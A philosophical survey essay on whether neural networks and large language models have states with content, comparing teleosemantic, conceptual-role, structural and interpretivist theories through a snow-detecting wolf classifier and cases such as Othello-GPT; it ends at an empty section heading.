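Evolution works on a population whose members vary, and some leave more offspring than others. Most neural networks learn by *gradient descent*, in which the computer calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, adjusts all the weights to reduce the error, and repeats. Training usually changes only one network, and the changes are calculated rather than random.

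Teleosemantics seems to require that a state persist because of its effects, not that training resemble evolution this closely. Gradient descent strengthens connections because they reduce error, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) argues that training meets the selection condition. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a post on an AI-alignment forum, drops the biological condition and proposes that something means what it has been optimised to reflect, whether by evolution or by gradient descent.

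Not everything in a trained network has a function. Some patterns in the activations are left over from the random initial weights, and others are side effects of useful changes to those weights. A probe can therefore detect a property from the activations even if the network has no state whose function is to track that property. A state has that function only if the information it carries affected the network's errors during training.

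### Whether a text-only model can represent the world

A *large language model* is a network trained on a very large amount of text. In *pre-training*, the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. Some models receive only text. The worry that their states are not about the world goes back to Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 whether anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the islanders' messages, and begins to answer them. The octopus may use the word "coconut" correctly without ever having encountered a coconut.

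Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that text-only models can have states that are about the world. They do not claim that the models understand anything or have minds. The published version (2026) gives two conditions for a state to be about the world. The state must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

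Neither condition mentions senses or a body. To show why, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does over a lifetime. A model trained to predict these recordings would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the feeling of kicking. But it would still be trained only to predict the next stretch of a recording, and we would still need to explain what connects its states to footballs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that the problem is still unsolved but agrees that connections among representations cannot replace a connection to things.

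The informational condition is easier to meet. What people write about wolves and uranium depends partly on what wolves and uranium are like, so text carries information about both. The connection is indirect, but most people who think about enriched uranium also know of it only indirectly.

The argument for the selection condition relies on *preference tuning*, a further stage of training that most chatbots go through. In a common method, people rank several of the model's answers to the same question by norms that usually include truthfulness. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Suppose the model is asked for the capital of Australia, and the raters prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney". Which answer is true depends on Australia, not on any text. If a state inside the model helps produce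 true answers, and tuning preserves it for that reason, the state has the function of carrying information about the world. A model that later answers "Sydney" has misrepresented something. It can make such mistakes often, because a state can have a function without performing it reliably.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about pre-training. Its immediate function is to predict text, but they argue that it can also select for states that track what the text describes. When writers can express the same fact in many ways, representing the fact once takes less capacity than memorising each wording. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could read the contents of each square from the model's activations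 with an error rate of 1.7%. Neel Nanda and colleagues then changed the activations so that they encoded one of the opponent's pieces as the model's own, and the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

A prompt can perhaps set a standard of success as well. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, a few colour words with the numbers that specify those colours on a screen, then asked for the numbers for other colour words. GPT-3 did well. Because colours determine whether such an answer is right, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the model acquires a function that concerns the world, but only while it processes the prompt.

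### The objection that training selects only for tracking text

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Jumbly Grindrod argues that next-token prediction does not provide the kind of function that grounds content. Developers could train a model on a sophisticated artificial language that nobody had ever interpreted. The objective would be the same as for English, but there would be nothing in the world for the model's states to be about. So the objective alone does not select for states about the world.

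This is true, but a state's function depends on why that state persisted, not only on the general objective. Evolution favours reproduction in both cave fish and eagles, but only eagles have eyes for spotting prey. Similarly, a state that tracks facts can help predict English but not the uninterpreted language, which describes no facts.

A more serious difficulty for the pre-training argument is that text sometimes misdescribes the world. Many stories describe wolves howling at the moon, and a model that predicts "moon" after "the wolves howled at the" reduces its error whether or not wolves do this. When writers are wrong, pre-training rewards the model for repeating their mistake. On Millikan's account, the state should then represent what people write, because that is the information the rest of the network needs. Othello-GPT does not resolve this difficulty. The moves played so far completely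 determine the position on the board, so a state that tracks the position also tracks a complicated property of the list of moves. Li and colleagues even used computer-generated games that nobody had played on a physical board. The experiment shows that predicting sequences can produce states that track a hidden structure behind them, but it is much weaker evidence that a model trained on stories and news represents wolves rather than writing about wolves.

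Preference tuning raises the same problem, with raters in place of writers. Goldstein and Levinstein say that models are trained to predict text and then to tell people what they want to hear, with no direct pressure towards truth. If the raters all believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, tuning would favour "Sydney". On Shea's test, the raters' beliefs explain the model's success more directly than the facts do, because the facts affect the rankings only through those beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the developers chose the raters and the norms in order to get true answers. The function would then depend on the developers' intentions, which already have content. That is acceptable for an account of machines, but not for a general account that explains content without presupposing it.

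Grindrod also argues that preference tuning is too marginal to matter, since the models were already impressive after pre-training. This seems less persuasive, because a short period of selection can give a state a function if it preserves the state for the right reason, even if it adds little to overall performance. It is hard to tell, though, whether tuning preserved a given state because of the information it carried or left it alone while changing the model's tone.

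The argument is strongest when a model's success doesn't depend on a writer's or rater's opinion. If developers reward a model when its code runs correctly, the model gets no reward for reproducing a popular but mistaken belief about the code. In a Brains Blog post published after the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robots whose training combines images, language and movement, so that some internal states persist because they help the robot change its surroundings as intended. Attaching an ordinary language model to a robot's controls would not have this effect, because it would not change the history of the model's states.

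In a comment on that post, Wojciech Kryszak objected that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. Most defenders of teleosemantics would accept that such a controller represents, say, a temperature. This means that even very simple systems can have content, which is consistent with Coelho Mollo and Millière's claims because they do not infer understanding from content.

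### What the snow unit represents

The snow classifier shows the disagreement between Millikan and Neander more clearly than the frog does. Training strengthened the connection from U to the label "wolf" because the label was right for 900 of the 1,000 photographs. The later layers use U to determine the label, and they succeed when U is active for wolves and inactive for dogs. On Millikan's account, therefore, U means "wolf", and the classifier's wrong labels are cases where U misrepresents the animal.

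Shea's account leads to the same answer. Suppose 250 of the wolf photographs and 250 of the dog photographs had contained snow. U would still have tracked snow perfectly, but labels based on it would have been right for only 500 of the 1,000 photographs, no better than guessing, and training would not have connected U to "wolf". So U's correlation with snow explains the classifier's success only because snow correlated with wolves.

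On Neander's account, U means "snow", because the part of the network that produces U responds to snow. The case for this reading is stronger than the case for "small dark moving thing" in the frog. A fly causes the frog's state by being small, dark and in motion, whereas the wolf in a photograph does not help activate U and is only near the snow that does. In this respect U is more like the state of the kimus, which never detect a snorf. Dretske's theory of recruitment also favours "snow", because U cannot have acquired the function of indicating wolves if it never reliably indicated them. Neander's theory has more trouble excluding the pattern of pixels as the content of U. U responds to the pixels as a means of responding to snow, but the snow was useful only as a sign of wolves, and white sand would have been equally useful if wolves had lived on beaches.

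U seems to represent snow rather than wolves, since this interpretation correctly predicts that an empty snowfield will activate the unit. "Wolf" seems the better interpretation of the final label, because the trainers compared that label with the animals in the photographs. But a defender of Millikan can reply that U is used only to produce that label.

The choice between Neander's theory and Millikan's affects how much someone would need to know about a network's past. Suppose engineers trained a second classifier on the same photographs, but to detect snow, and it ended up with the same weights as the first. On Neander's theory, U means "snow" in both. On Millikan's, it means "wolf" in the first, where it is wrong about 100 photographs, and "snow" in the second, where it is never wrong. Someone who had only the weights could not tell the two networks apart, so to know what U means on Millikan's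 theory, they would have to find out which labels the engineers had used.

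## Theories that ground content in inferential role and structure

According to *conceptual role semantics*, a state's content is its role in a thinker's inferences and decisions. Its history matters less than how it now interacts with other states. The theory descends from Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. It is most successful with concepts that causal theories struggle to explain, such as democracy. On this view, someone can have that concept because they can reason about voting, power and consent, even if no democracy has ever affected them directly.

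### How inference could fix the meaning of "and"

People who understand the word "and" tend to accept "P and Q" if they accept P and accept Q, and tend to accept P and to accept Q if they accept "P and Q". Gilbert Harman, in a 1987 paper excerpted in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, proposed that any concept with this role expresses conjunction. The proposal explains what "and" means even though there is no "and" in the world that could cause people to think of it. The inferences are only tendencies, because someone who accepts P and accepts Q, and then notices that together they imply something absurd, may give up P instead of accepting "P and Q".

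Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, treats "if" in the same way. Suppose a symbol in someone's head joins "Felix is a cat" to "Felix is an animal". It means "if ... then" when it has effects like these:

- Accepting that Felix is a cat tends to make the person accept that Felix is an animal.
- Accepting that Felix is not an animal tends to make the person accept that Felix is not a cat.
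- Wondering whether Felix is an animal tends to start a search for whether Felix is a cat.

We could in principle describe these effects without saying what any of the symbols mean, as a reductive theory requires. On Block's account, conceptual role includes only the effects that matter to inference and decision, so it leaves out, for example, how many milliseconds an inference takes.

The theory also explains how people learn words that they cannot define separately. Students of Newtonian mechanics learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by solving problems with them, because every definition of one uses the others.

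### Roles inside and outside the head

In Block's theory, a concept's role includes only what happens within the body, from sensory signals through inference to bodily movements. Harman extends the role to things in the outside world, so part of what makes a concept the concept of red is that red objects bring it into use.

Hilary Putnam's 1975 Twin Earth thought experiment shows that internal role cannot determine reference. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that its lakes contain a different liquid, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. A person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth make the same inferences with the word "water", but they refer to different liquids. Block accepts this conclusion and divides meaning into two factors. The first is internal role, which explains why both people would jump into a lake if their clothes caught fire. The second is reference, which needs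 a separate theory, perhaps a causal one.

Harman tries to explain meaning with a single factor, the word's role. Suppose a traveller from Earth lands in a lake of XYZ and radios home, "Surrounded by water". The message should be false, even though the traveller is now using "water" in response to perceiving XYZ. Harman answers that the word's role depends on the liquid the traveller normally deals with. For people who cannot tell elms from beeches, he includes the role that "elm" has in the minds of experts. Block objects that these additions amount to a theory of reference under another name, and this seems right. Whether a theory uses one factor or two, something besides inference has to connect the word to the world.

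Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a problem for the two-factor theory in 1992. If role and reference are independent, it is unclear why no belief has the role of "four is a prime number" and the truth condition of "water is wet". A two-factor theorist needs to explain why a belief's role normally matches its truth condition.

### Would any two people share a concept?

Holism about meaning is the view that the meaning of each word or state depends on its relations to all the others. Suppose Ann infers from "it is a tiger" that it is dangerous, and Ben, who knows tigers only from cartoons, does not. If every inference helps to fix content, Ann and Ben have different concepts of a tiger. The difference also spreads to "dangerous", which Ann connects to tigers and Ben does not. No two people make all the same inferences, so no two people would share any concept. Ben would not be disagreeing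 with Ann when he says that tigers are harmless. Block (1998), in *Holism*, adds that the view makes it hard to understand how anyone changes their mind, because what a person rejects today would differ in meaning from what they accepted yesterday.

One response is to count only some inferences, such as the one from "tiger" to "animal". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism*, this seems to require a distinction between truths that hold by meaning alone and truths about the world, and philosophers have doubted that distinction since W. V. Quine attacked it in 1951. Block's earlier paper also objects that if we leave out facts such as that cats purr, the inferences that remain for "cat" are the same as those for "dog".

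Block prefers to ask how similar two people's meanings are rather than whether they mean the same thing. Decision theorists made a comparable change when they replaced believing and not believing with degrees of belief. If Ann and Ben share nine out of ten inferences about tigers, their concepts are similar enough for Ben to learn from Ann that tigers bite.

However, to count shared inferences we must already know that Ann's "animal" matches Ben's "animal", which on this theory depends on further inferences. We can avoid this problem by comparing all their states at once and looking for the pairing of Ann's with Ben's that preserves the most connections. This method is reasonable, and researchers use related ones to measure how similar two neural networks are. It treats similarity of meaning as a match between two structures, but such a match does not connect either Ann's states or Ben's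 to tigers.

Conceptual role theories must also allow for mistakes. If all of Ben's inferences help to define his concept of a tiger, it is hard to see how any of them could be wrong. Block leaves open whether roles include well-known fallacies, such as expecting a coin to land heads because it has just landed tails several times, but notes that theorists must decide. Others, including Robert Brandom, define roles by the inferences a thinker ought to make. A reductive theorist who follows them must explain "ought" in physical terms.

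### Representing by mirroring

A map represents a region because distances on the paper match distances on the ground. Several philosophers have proposed that mental states represent in a similar way. In 1991 Chris Swoyer emphasised that such a match in structure lets us reason about one thing by examining another, as when we measure a distance on a map instead of walking it. Robert Cummins argued in a 1996 book that mental representation is based on this kind of match, and Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie applied the idea to brains and neural networks in 2004.

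Their central notion is *structural correspondence*, a mapping under which relations among internal states mirror relations among the things represented. In symbols, a mapping f takes each internal state x to a thing f(x), so that

R(x, y) holds if and only if S(f(x), f(y)) holds,

where R is a relation among the states and S a relation among the things. For a map, R might be "is two centimetres from" and S "is two kilometres from". The states need not resemble the things individually. As Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, explains, a network's state for "dog" need not share any property with dogs, provided that the network's states relate to each other as the things do.

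This view gives content a clear practical use, because the match that makes an accurate map represent a region also helps a walker find the way. The view has more trouble with inaccurate maps. Suppose someone draws a map of Oslo with two districts swapped. If a map represents whatever it mirrors, this is a perfect map of any place laid out that way, rather than a bad map of Oslo. Cummins therefore distinguished a representation's content from its *target*, the thing a system uses it to represent on a given occasion, and counted a mismatch between them as error. But Cummins explained targets by function, so mirroring alone does not determine that the map is about Oslo.

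### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that we can learn only the structure of the physical world from physics. Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that knowing only the world's structure means knowing almost nothing about it. His objection applies equally to the idea that states represent whatever they share a structure with.

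Suppose a map has three dots in a row, related by R, "is to the left of". We can pair the first dot with a spoon, the second with a cloud and the third with the Eiffel Tower. We can then define a relation S that holds from the spoon to the cloud, from the cloud to the tower, from the spoon to the tower, and in no other case. The dots, related by R, now exactly mirror the objects, related by S.

The same construction works for any one-to-one mapping f from the states to some objects. We define S as the relation that holds between f(x) and f(y) exactly when R holds between x and y, so the correspondence follows from the definition. The consequence for Russell, according to *Is Structure Not Enough*, is that once we say only that some system of relations has a given structure, the only thing left to discover by observation is how many things there are.

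A natural and reasonable objection is that S is an arbitrary list of pairs rather than a real relation, and that a map concerns distance. But whoever makes it is no longer relying on structure alone, because they have also specified which relation among the objects counts.

### Putnam's permutation argument

Newman's objection concerns structures whose relations nobody has specified. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam showed that a similar problem arises for a whole language, even if we know which of its sentences are true.

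Imagine a world that contains only a wolf called Akela, a dog called Rex and a sheep called Dolly. The wolf is chasing the sheep, and nothing else is chasing anything. We now relabel the animals, so that each name refers to a different one, and reinterpret the predicates to match:

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Akela" | the wolf | the dog |
| "Rex" | the dog | the sheep |
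| "Dolly" | the sheep | the wolf |
| "is a wolf" | applies to the wolf | applies to the dog |
| "chases" | holds from the wolf to the sheep | holds from the dog to the wolf |

"Akela chases Dolly" is true on the ordinary interpretation. On the permuted one, "Akela" refers to the dog, "Dolly" refers to the wolf, and "chases" is true of the dog and the wolf, in that order, so the sentence is still true. "Rex is a wolf" is false on both, because the permuted "Rex" refers to the sheep and the permuted "is a wolf" applies only to the dog. "Every wolf chases something" stays true. Every sentence we can build from these words keeps its truth value, because we permuted the predicates in the same way as the names.

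Putnam extended the argument to other possible circumstances. We can reinterpret the words so that "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in the actual world, while "A cat is on a mat" remains true in exactly the same possible circumstances as before. Quine had drawn a related conclusion about translation.

The permutation leaves every inference unchanged, so a thinker's internal roles are the same on both interpretations. We can work out from structure and internal role how many things a set of thoughts requires and how the thoughts are organised, but not which things the thoughts are about or which relations among those things they describe.

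### Ruling out the wrong interpretations

The most direct reply is to anchor some states to their causes. Three names can be matched with three animals, one each, in six ways. If the sheep causes people to say "Dolly", only two ways remain, and if the dog also causes them to say "Rex", only one does. A few anchored states can then settle the content of others through their structural relations. But nobody has causal contact with most of the wolves in the world, so these constraints don't rule out a permutation that leaves every familiar object alone and swaps an unknown wolf with a stone on a distant mountain. Each anchor also faces the problem of distance.

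Putnam's more general answer to this reply was that the claim that reference depends on causation is itself a sentence, and we could reinterpret the word "causation" along with everything else. David Lewis responded in "Putnam's Paradox" (1984) that this misunderstands the proposal. The causal theorist requires causation itself to connect the word to the thing, and does not require the sentence about causation to come out true under an interpretation. Lewis seems right, because otherwise the same argument would defeat any theory of reference.

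Shea adopts a different restriction and counts only the correspondences that a system uses. The cells in a rat's brain that correspond to a maze also correspond to a suitably chosen set of spoons, but only the correspondence with the maze explains how the rat finds its food. This answers Newman's objection well, but it makes content depend on the rat's task as well as on the structure in its head.

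Lewis's own proposal, in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), appeals to the objects instead of the thinker. Some properties are more *natural* than others. Things that share a natural property, such as a particular electric charge, resemble each other and behave alike, while things that share an unnatural one, such as being either a wolf or a stone found on a Tuesday, may have nothing else in common. Lewis held that when several interpretations fit a thinker's sentences equally well, the correct one assigns the most natural properties. In a world of many animals, most permutations would make "wolf" apply to an assortment of puddles, sheep and stones, so naturalness would exclude those permutations.

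Newman foresaw this kind of move. *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* quotes his objection that it drives the defence back to the "much less tenable" distinction between trivial and important relations. Lewis would answer that naturalness belongs to the world and does not depend on what anyone finds important. Appealing to naturalness is a plausible way to exclude wild permutations, but it helps much less in deciding between close rivals such as "wolf" and "wolf or dog", since wolves and dogs together also form a fairly natural group. Lewis measured a property's naturalness by how briefly we could define it in terms of perfectly natural properties, but nobody can write a definition of "wolf" in terms of properties such as electric charge. Yudkowsky's simple boundary has the same problem.

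### Piantadosi and Hill on language models

Conceptual role semantics suggests an answer to Bender and Koller's thought experiment about an octopus that learns to use the word "coconut" without encountering a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that a model trained only on text can have much of what makes words meaningful, because meaning comes mainly from how concepts relate to one another.

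They begin with terms that have meaning but refer to nothing, such as "perpetual motion machine" and "aphid-sized accordion". They then argue that reference does not determine even the meaning of "postage stamp". Stamps could be glass, microscopic or larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Roughly, something is a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, everyone understood at once that they could buy stamps with a card.

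A model that connects stamps with letters, payment and delivery in the right way would therefore have part of the meaning of "stamp". Piantadosi and Hill think that models can learn these connections from text because human thoughts produced the text, just as measurements of the moon's motion can reveal the law of gravity that governs it. They infer that we can tell what a model means only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, not from its training objective or architecture. They do not claim that current models fully match human concepts, and they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role.

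These examples show that a concept can have meaning without a referent of its own, but they don't show that a whole system of concepts could have meaning if none of them referred to anything. People understand the phrase "aphid-sized accordion" without ever having seen one because they know the words "aphid" and "accordion", which do refer to things. Similarly, they can understand what a stamp is through the words "letter" and "payment", which also refer to things.

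The evidence about relations is also uneven. Much of it compares distances between a model's internal states with people's judgements of word similarity. But *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an overview of the philosophical debate, notes that role semantics traditionally requires sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine. Similarity is symmetric, whereas inference is not. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, anyone who has the concept of a vixen will infer from "x is a vixen" that x is a mammal, but not the reverse. A model could place "vixen" near "mammal" without reflecting that the inference holds in only one direction.

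Success at drawing inferences is better evidence, and Søgaard finds it odd to deny that language models have this side of meaning, given how well they judge whether one sentence follows from another. Experiments can also test inferential roles directly. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes work by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who altered the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as someone with that belief would. But when researchers prompted it with "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". The edit had changed only some of the inferences that belong to the belief. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because GPT-J dates from 2021 and a crude edit might miss part of a role that the unedited model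 has. But it does show how an experimenter could find that a model has only part of a role.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that an inferential role is not enough to give even "and" its meaning. An AND-gate, a simple electronic component, outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. This pattern matches the rules for "and", but many systems have it, including electrical panels that represent nothing. They conclude that a language model's "and" expresses conjunction only if what it joins already expresses propositions. The gate's pattern also does not determine which logical word it would express. The gate computes "and" if we read 1 as "true", but it computes "or" if we read 0 as "true", because it then outputs "true" whenever at least one input is "true".

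A defender of Harman can reply that the rules for "and" concern accepting and rejecting, which affect a person's actions differently, whereas nothing in the gate distinguishes accepting from rejecting. This is a good reply for people, and perhaps for a model that acts on its conclusions, but it relies on extending the role of "and" from inference to action.

The permutation argument applies to the model's other words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine English*, a language with the same syntax as English but whose words mean entirely different things. If speakers of English* had produced the same training text, the model would plausibly have learned the same weights. Its states would then have the same internal roles whether the people who wrote "wolf" were talking about wolves or about something else.

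Piantadosi and Hill could accept this, since they claim that language models have meaning without reference. In Block's terms, they have a good case that the models have at least part of the internal factor, but English* shows that the internal factor does not give them the external one. Søgaard thinks structure can go further, because researchers have matched the word representations of two languages without a dictionary by aligning their geometries. This is impressive, and it avoids Newman's objection because the researchers specify the relations on both sides in advance. But it connects one set of representations to another, and English* would align with German just as well as English does. Søgaard says alignment provides "weak" reference, as distinct from reference to the world itself.

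### What the snow unit's role is

In the original classifier, U has almost no internal role. Some pattern of inputs activates it, and it turns one output on and the other off. If an engineer swapped the words attached to the two outputs, the network would label most of the wolves as dogs, but nothing inside it would change. Without the photographs and the labels, U could mean almost anything.

If the role includes them, the two main candidates for U's content are "snow", because snow activates U, and "wolf", because U produces that label. A theorist who gives more weight to what follows from a state should choose "wolf".

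Now suppose the engineers add photographs of ski slopes and a third label, "ski slope". A new unit, L, becomes active when a photograph contains a ski lift. The classifier answers "ski slope" when both U and L are active, "wolf" when only U is, and "dog" when U is inactive. If U meant "wolf", the classifier would be inferring a ski slope from a wolf and a ski lift, which makes little sense. If U means "snow", the classifier infers a ski slope from snow and a lift, and guesses that there is a wolf from snow without a lift. The second interpretation explains both labels, so the role theorist should now choose "snow".

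U still responds to snow as it did before. On Dretske's or Neander's theory its content was "snow" all along, but on this theory its content changed because the engineers added a unit and a label elsewhere. This is a small example of holism. Block's reply about similarity makes it less worrying, because U's two roles overlap. U has the same cause in both classifiers, and in both it leads to the label "wolf" when there is no ski lift. If more labels depended on U, they would rule out more interpretations, so role should narrow down the content of a state that affects many others in a large network more than that of a unit with one or two uses.

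## Theories that ground content in the best interpretation of the whole system

In the ski-slope example, we chose between "snow" and "wolf" by asking which interpretation made better sense of everything the classifier did. According to *interpretivism*, a system has the beliefs, desires and meanings it does because the best overall interpretation of it assigns them. An interpretation assigns contents to all the states together and succeeds or fails as a whole, so an interpretivist does not look for a special relation, such as causation or selection, between one state and one thing.

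### Quine's field linguist

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", then asks "Gavagai?" on other occasions and records when people agree.

These records fit "rabbit" and "undetached part of a rabbit" equally well, because one is present whenever the other is. The linguist might point to an ear, then to a foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If people say yes, that seems to rule out parts, since an ear is not a foot. But the linguist must first have translated the local expression for "is the same as". If it means "belongs with", people would also say yes if "gavagai" meant a rabbit part. Any evidence about one word depends on how the linguist has translated others, and the linguist can compensate for a change in one translation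 by changing another.

Quine concluded that two linguists could write translation manuals that both fit everything the speakers would ever say but disagree with each other, and that no fact would make either one right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* connects this conclusion with the assumption that we must study what people mean from the outside, as someone trying to understand them would. Without that assumption the argument shows much less, because a causal theorist could accept that no conversation would settle which manual is right and still think that facts about the speakers' brains and surroundings settle it.

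### Davidson's two unknowns

Donald Davidson's *Radical Interpretation* (1973) extended Quine's problem of translation to belief. Suppose an interpreter can tell that Kurt holds the sentence "Es regnet" to be true, but does not know what it means. Kurt holds it true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes about the weather. The interpreter could infer either of these from the other, but Kurt's behaviour reveals only their joint result. Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) therefore requires the interpreter to work out both at once. It compares this to decision theory, where a person's choice reflects both how probable they think an outcome is and how much they want it.

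The interpreter starts by assuming that Kurt is mostly right, which is known as the *principle of charity*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence and correspondence: the interpreter should find the speaker's beliefs largely consistent with one another and largely true of the surroundings. If Kurt and his neighbours hold "Es regnet" true mostly when rain is falling near them, the interpreter concludes that it means that it is raining. Kurt can still be wrong occasionally, such as when a garden sprinkler wets the window. But if an interpretation made him wrong nearly every time, we would have no reason to think he was talking about rain.

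### Lewis's problem about Karl

David Lewis replied to Davidson in a paper with the same title. Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the masses and charges of his particles, the light and sound that reach him, how he moves, his physical history, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. From these facts we have to work out Karl's beliefs and desires, as we would express them and as he would, and the truth conditions of his sentences. Lewis proposed six constraints on the answer:

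| Principle | What a correct interpretation does |
|---|---|
| Charity | gives Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, by our lights, allowing for his evidence and upbringing |
| Rationalization | gives him beliefs and desires that provide good reasons for his bodily movements |
| Truthfulness | makes Karl and the people he talks to try to speak truly in their language, and expect this of each other |
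| Generativity | derives the meanings of his sentences from a finite and fairly simple set of rules |
| Manifestation | matches his beliefs, as put in his own words, to what he is disposed to say, unless he has a reason to deceive |
| Triangle | gives him the same attitudes whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Lewis took these principles from the common-sense theory that people use to understand one another. He held that this theory implicitly defines belief and desire, so something counts as Karl's system of beliefs, desires and meanings if and only if it more or less conforms to the principles. Lewis left out the discoveries of brain science because he thought that including them would change the subject from belief and desire as people ordinarily understand them.

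Suppose Karl bars his door when a grey animal appears at dusk. Let p be the probability he gives to its being a wolf, and L the loss he would expect if he left the door open to a wolf. If barring the door costs him 1, he should bar it when

pL > 1.

Karl might think the animal is probably a wolf and be only mildly afraid of wolves (p = 0.9, L = 2), or think it is probably a dog and be terrified of wolves (p = 0.1, L = 18). Both interpretations give pL = 1.8, so barring the door is reasonable on either. If most of the grey animals he has met at dusk were wolves, he ought to give this one a high probability of being a wolf, so the first interpretation is better by the principle of charity.

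The theory also allows for mistakes. Lewis's improved version of charity attributes to Karl the errors we would have made with his evidence. If the animal is a dog that looks just like a wolf in the dusk, Karl wrongly believes that it is a wolf. We could make his belief true by reading it as "a wolf or a dog", but we could not then explain why he bars the door, since he leaves it open to dogs in daylight. This handles the disjunction problem well for beliefs that guide many different actions, but it does little for a state with only one use.

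Lewis preferred to settle Karl's attitudes first, treating his speech as just more behaviour, and then to work out what his sentences mean. He thought Davidson relied too much on language, and that Davidson's smaller problem might have no determinate answer even if the full problem did.

Lewis accepted two kinds of indeterminacy. Quine's examples had convinced him that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not determine the meanings of their parts. He also expected that in some cases no interpretation would fit every principle perfectly and several compromises would be equally good. But he refused to accept that two interpretations could both fit perfectly and still differ about what Karl believes. He called this a credo. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed two such interpretations, he would conclude that we had missed a constraint, so it is hard to see what could count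 as evidence against his view. He later proposed a further constraint, that a correct interpretation favours natural properties.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis corrected his earlier focus on a single person. He considers a model of pocket calculator in which a certain hardware state stores a particular number. If a defect changes what this state does in one calculator, the state still stores that number, because the best interpretation of the model as a whole assigns that number to it. Similarly, what Karl believes depends on the best scheme for interpreting people like him. Lewis can therefore say that a state is malfunctioning without appealing, as Millikan does, to natural selection. He admits, however, that it may be unclear which kind Karl belongs to.

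The contents that Lewis assigned this way are narrow: they depend on the states in Karl's head and their causal roles. Pierre, for example, has heard that a city called "Londres" is pretty. If the city he had heard called by that name were Bristol, he would be in the same psychological state, but it would be wrong to say he believes London is pretty. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, considers Lewis's account the most explicit and best-developed attempt to explain content from the inside.

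### Dennett and real patterns

Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) explains belief and desire in terms of prediction. We can predict a chess computer's moves from its circuits or from the design of its program, but we usually do better by assuming that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are, and will make a good move. Dennett calls this last strategy the *intentional stance*. On his view, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail this way has beliefs and desires, whatever its internal structure.

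In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that beliefs are real, even though his account makes them sound like useful fictions. He held that a pattern exists in some data if there is a way to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item, even if the description contains errors. For example, a picture of black and white bars still contains the bars after someone has changed a tenth of the dots at random, because "bars, with these exceptions" is shorter than a list of all the dots. Beliefs are real in the same sense, since someone who tracked only particles would miss a pattern that makes people easy to predict.

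Dennett accepted that two interpreters could find different patterns in the same person, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no further fact about which interpreter was right. On this point he is closer to Quine than to Lewis. Still, by his standard a pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it, because data can be compressible before anyone compresses it.

### Williams's layers

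Robert Williams's *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020) tries to fill a gap in Lewis's principles. Karl senses and acts only at the surface of his body. We could therefore attribute to him beliefs and desires only about his immediate surroundings, and his movements would still be consistent with those attitudes.

Williams first assigns contents to perceptions and intentions based on their functions, much as teleosemantics does. The correct interpretation of Karl's beliefs and desires is then the one that makes his actions most reasonable given what he perceives. "Reasonable" here means more than consistent. Someone who sees a wolf walk behind a barn and then has no opinion about whether the wolf still exists may be consistent, but is ignoring good evidence. Interpretations that limit Karl's beliefs to his immediate surroundings are worse because they make him unreasonable in this way.

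This seems an improvement because it uses each theory where it is strongest. Functions give definite contents to perceptions, and interpretation gives contents to thoughts about democracy or next year's weather. However, Williams explains content partly by what people ought to believe, so the account is fully physical only if someone can explain that "ought" in physical terms too.

### A lookup table that behaves like a person

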